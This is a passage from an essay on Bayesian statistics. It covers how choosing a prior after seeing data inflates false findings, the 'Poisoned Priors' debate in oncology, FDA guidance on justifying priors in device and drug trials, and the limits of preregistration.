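Some psychologists object to Bayes factors because the prior is one more thing for a researcher to choose. Rouder (2015), replying to a version of this complaint by Savalei and Dunn, argued that a Bayesian model needs a prior to predict data, and that nobody can evaluate the evidence without predictions. His argument doesn't settle how much harm the extra choice does, but we can calculate the harm in a simple case.

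In a study with 100 observations, a variance of 1 and no true effect, a researcher who fixes a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in advance has about a 0.9 per cent chance of getting a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect. A researcher who looks at the data first, and then picks the standard deviation that makes the Bayes factor largest, has about a 2.9 per cent chance. In a borderline case, the chosen standard deviation would be about 0.2, which would look reasonable in print. Putting the whole prior on the observed average would raise the chance to 14 per cent, but only if readers accepted a prior that matched the data exactly.

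Choosing a prior's width after seeing the data roughly triples the rate of false findings, while Simonsohn's four tricks raised a similar rate about twentyfold. A researcher who wants a particular answer therefore has more to gain from selecting the data than from adjusting the prior's width, and is less likely to be caught. This supports the view that requiring priors leaves most opportunities for bias untouched. But simulations show only what researchers could do, and nobody has shown that people who must state their priors select their data more than others do.

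Researchers can also switch between methods. A common strategy is to run a significance test first and calculate a Bayes factor only if the result is not significant, to show that there is no effect. *A cautionary note against selective applications of the Bayes factor* (2024) uses simulations to examine whether this strategy creates bias. It could, for example, if 100 observations average 0.2. The p-value is then 0.046, so the researcher reports an effect and stops. Under the prior with a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor for the same data is 0.72, slightly in favour of no effect, but the researcher never calculates it.

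In *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, Coker, Rudin and King (2018) treat the prior as one of many choices researchers make, along with which variables to include and which outliers to remove. They use the word "hacking" for what honest researchers do when choosing among reasonable options. These researchers have a lot of discretion and little objective guidance, and they can see which answer each option gives. Psychologists have found that people in this position tend to drift towards the answer they favour. One remedy might be a much larger Bayesian model that covers every possible choice, but Coker and colleagues advise against it because it would need many more priors, and researchers rarely have information to base them on.

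Researchers could instead report the smallest and largest result that any reasonable analysis of the data could give. If that range is wide but the published results all fall close together, the whole field may share a bias. Researchers don't have to recognise or admit a bias for this to work, but someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable.

### Poisoned priors in medicine

Moyé's fear that weak claims would enter medicine through the back door was conditional. In the 2008 passage that Sprenger quotes, Moyé predicts that this will happen "without specific safeguards".

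Park (2022) writes in *Poisoned Priors* as a radiation oncologist who has to decide how to treat patients. Some people in medicine are considering Bayesian statistics as a replacement for significance tests. Park notes that MD Anderson, which many regard as the world's leading cancer centre, has a strong Bayesian group that has already completed two early-phase Bayesian studies in radiation oncology.

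Early-phase trials are usually small, so a biased prior could do the most harm there. In the example of the sceptic and the enthusiast, after 20 patients the sceptic gave a probability of 0.36 to the claim that the treatment works more often than not, and the enthusiast gave 0.97. A cancer centre that had developed the treatment would probably choose a prior closer to the enthusiast's, and might do so sincerely.

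In his reply to Park in *More on p-values etc etc etc*, Gelman accepts that the hard cases are those with equivocal data. He thinks conflicts of interest are a real problem with any method, and that throwing away data doesn't solve them. He would rather reduce them through openness and feedback, and mentions prediction markets as a crude example. People who bet on whether a drug will succeed lose money if they let their hopes bias their estimates. This kind of feedback is a stronger check than disclosure because it doesn't depend on candour, but it works only if someone eventually finds out whether the drug succeeded.

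### What regulators ask for

Regulators can provide the safeguards that Moyé wanted, because they see the plan for a trial before it starts and can refuse to accept the result. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to agree on the prior with the agency in advance. The FDA accepts priors based on data from earlier studies more readily than priors based on expert opinion. It also considers how probable the manufacturer's claim would be on the prior alone, and how often the planned trial would wrongly favour a useless device.

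An invented example shows why those two checks matter. Suppose a device succeeds if the posterior probability of any benefit is above 0.975. The manufacturer proposes a normal prior for the benefit with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and plans a trial with a standard error of 0.1. Under the prior alone, the probability of a benefit is 0.999, so the device would meet the rule before the trial began. If the trial then found exactly no benefit, the posterior probability would still be 0.98. A device with no benefit would succeed 59 per cent of the time, whereas regulators usually allow such a device to succeed 2.5 per cent of the time.

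The FDA can reject this prior from the numbers alone, whatever the manufacturer believes. In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials, the agency also expects companies to justify their priors. In both cases, it treats the prior as an assumption that the company has to defend and does not rely on publication alone to keep companies honest.

Strict limits on false approvals can cancel much of the benefit of using a prior. If the manufacturer's prior of 0.3 came from several good trials of nearly identical devices, ignoring it would expose more patients to a comparison whose answer is already fairly clear. The agency then has to judge how similar the devices are, which is a question about background information, and it can ask for the trial reports before it decides.

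### Fixing the prior in advance

A researcher who states a prior in a published article may have chosen it after seeing the results, as Bem and colleagues did with their knowledge-based prior. Preregistration prevents this because the researcher records the prior publicly, with a date, before collecting any data. In the example of 100 observations, false findings would then stay at 0.9 per cent instead of rising to 2.9.

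Preregistration does not make a prior better justified. The manufacturer with the prior centred on 0.3 could register that prior years in advance and still mislead everyone who looked only at the posterior. A researcher could also run five trials, register a prior for each, and publish only one, although readers could find the other four by searching the register.

Registering only the prior would also leave Simonsohn's tricks available. To block them, the researcher has to register the sample size, outcome measure, conditions and rules for excluding data as well. This would bring the rates of false Bayes factors and false p-values, 20.8 and 20.1 per cent respectively, back down to about 1 per cent. Most of the protection therefore comes from fixing the analysis in advance, which frequentists can do without stating a prior.

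A strict commitment to a registered prior is hard to reconcile with Gelman's practice of revising a prior when the results make no sense. Researchers can reduce the conflict by running prior predictive checks before registration and reporting any later change next to the original analysis. Readers can then see how the change affected the conclusion, whether it corrected a mistake or moved the result toward what the researcher wanted.

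If enough scientists registered dated priors, readers could also compare them with later, larger studies of the same effects. This would show whether researchers who developed a treatment had tended to expect too much of it, and by how much, just as head office could check its directors' forecasts against results.
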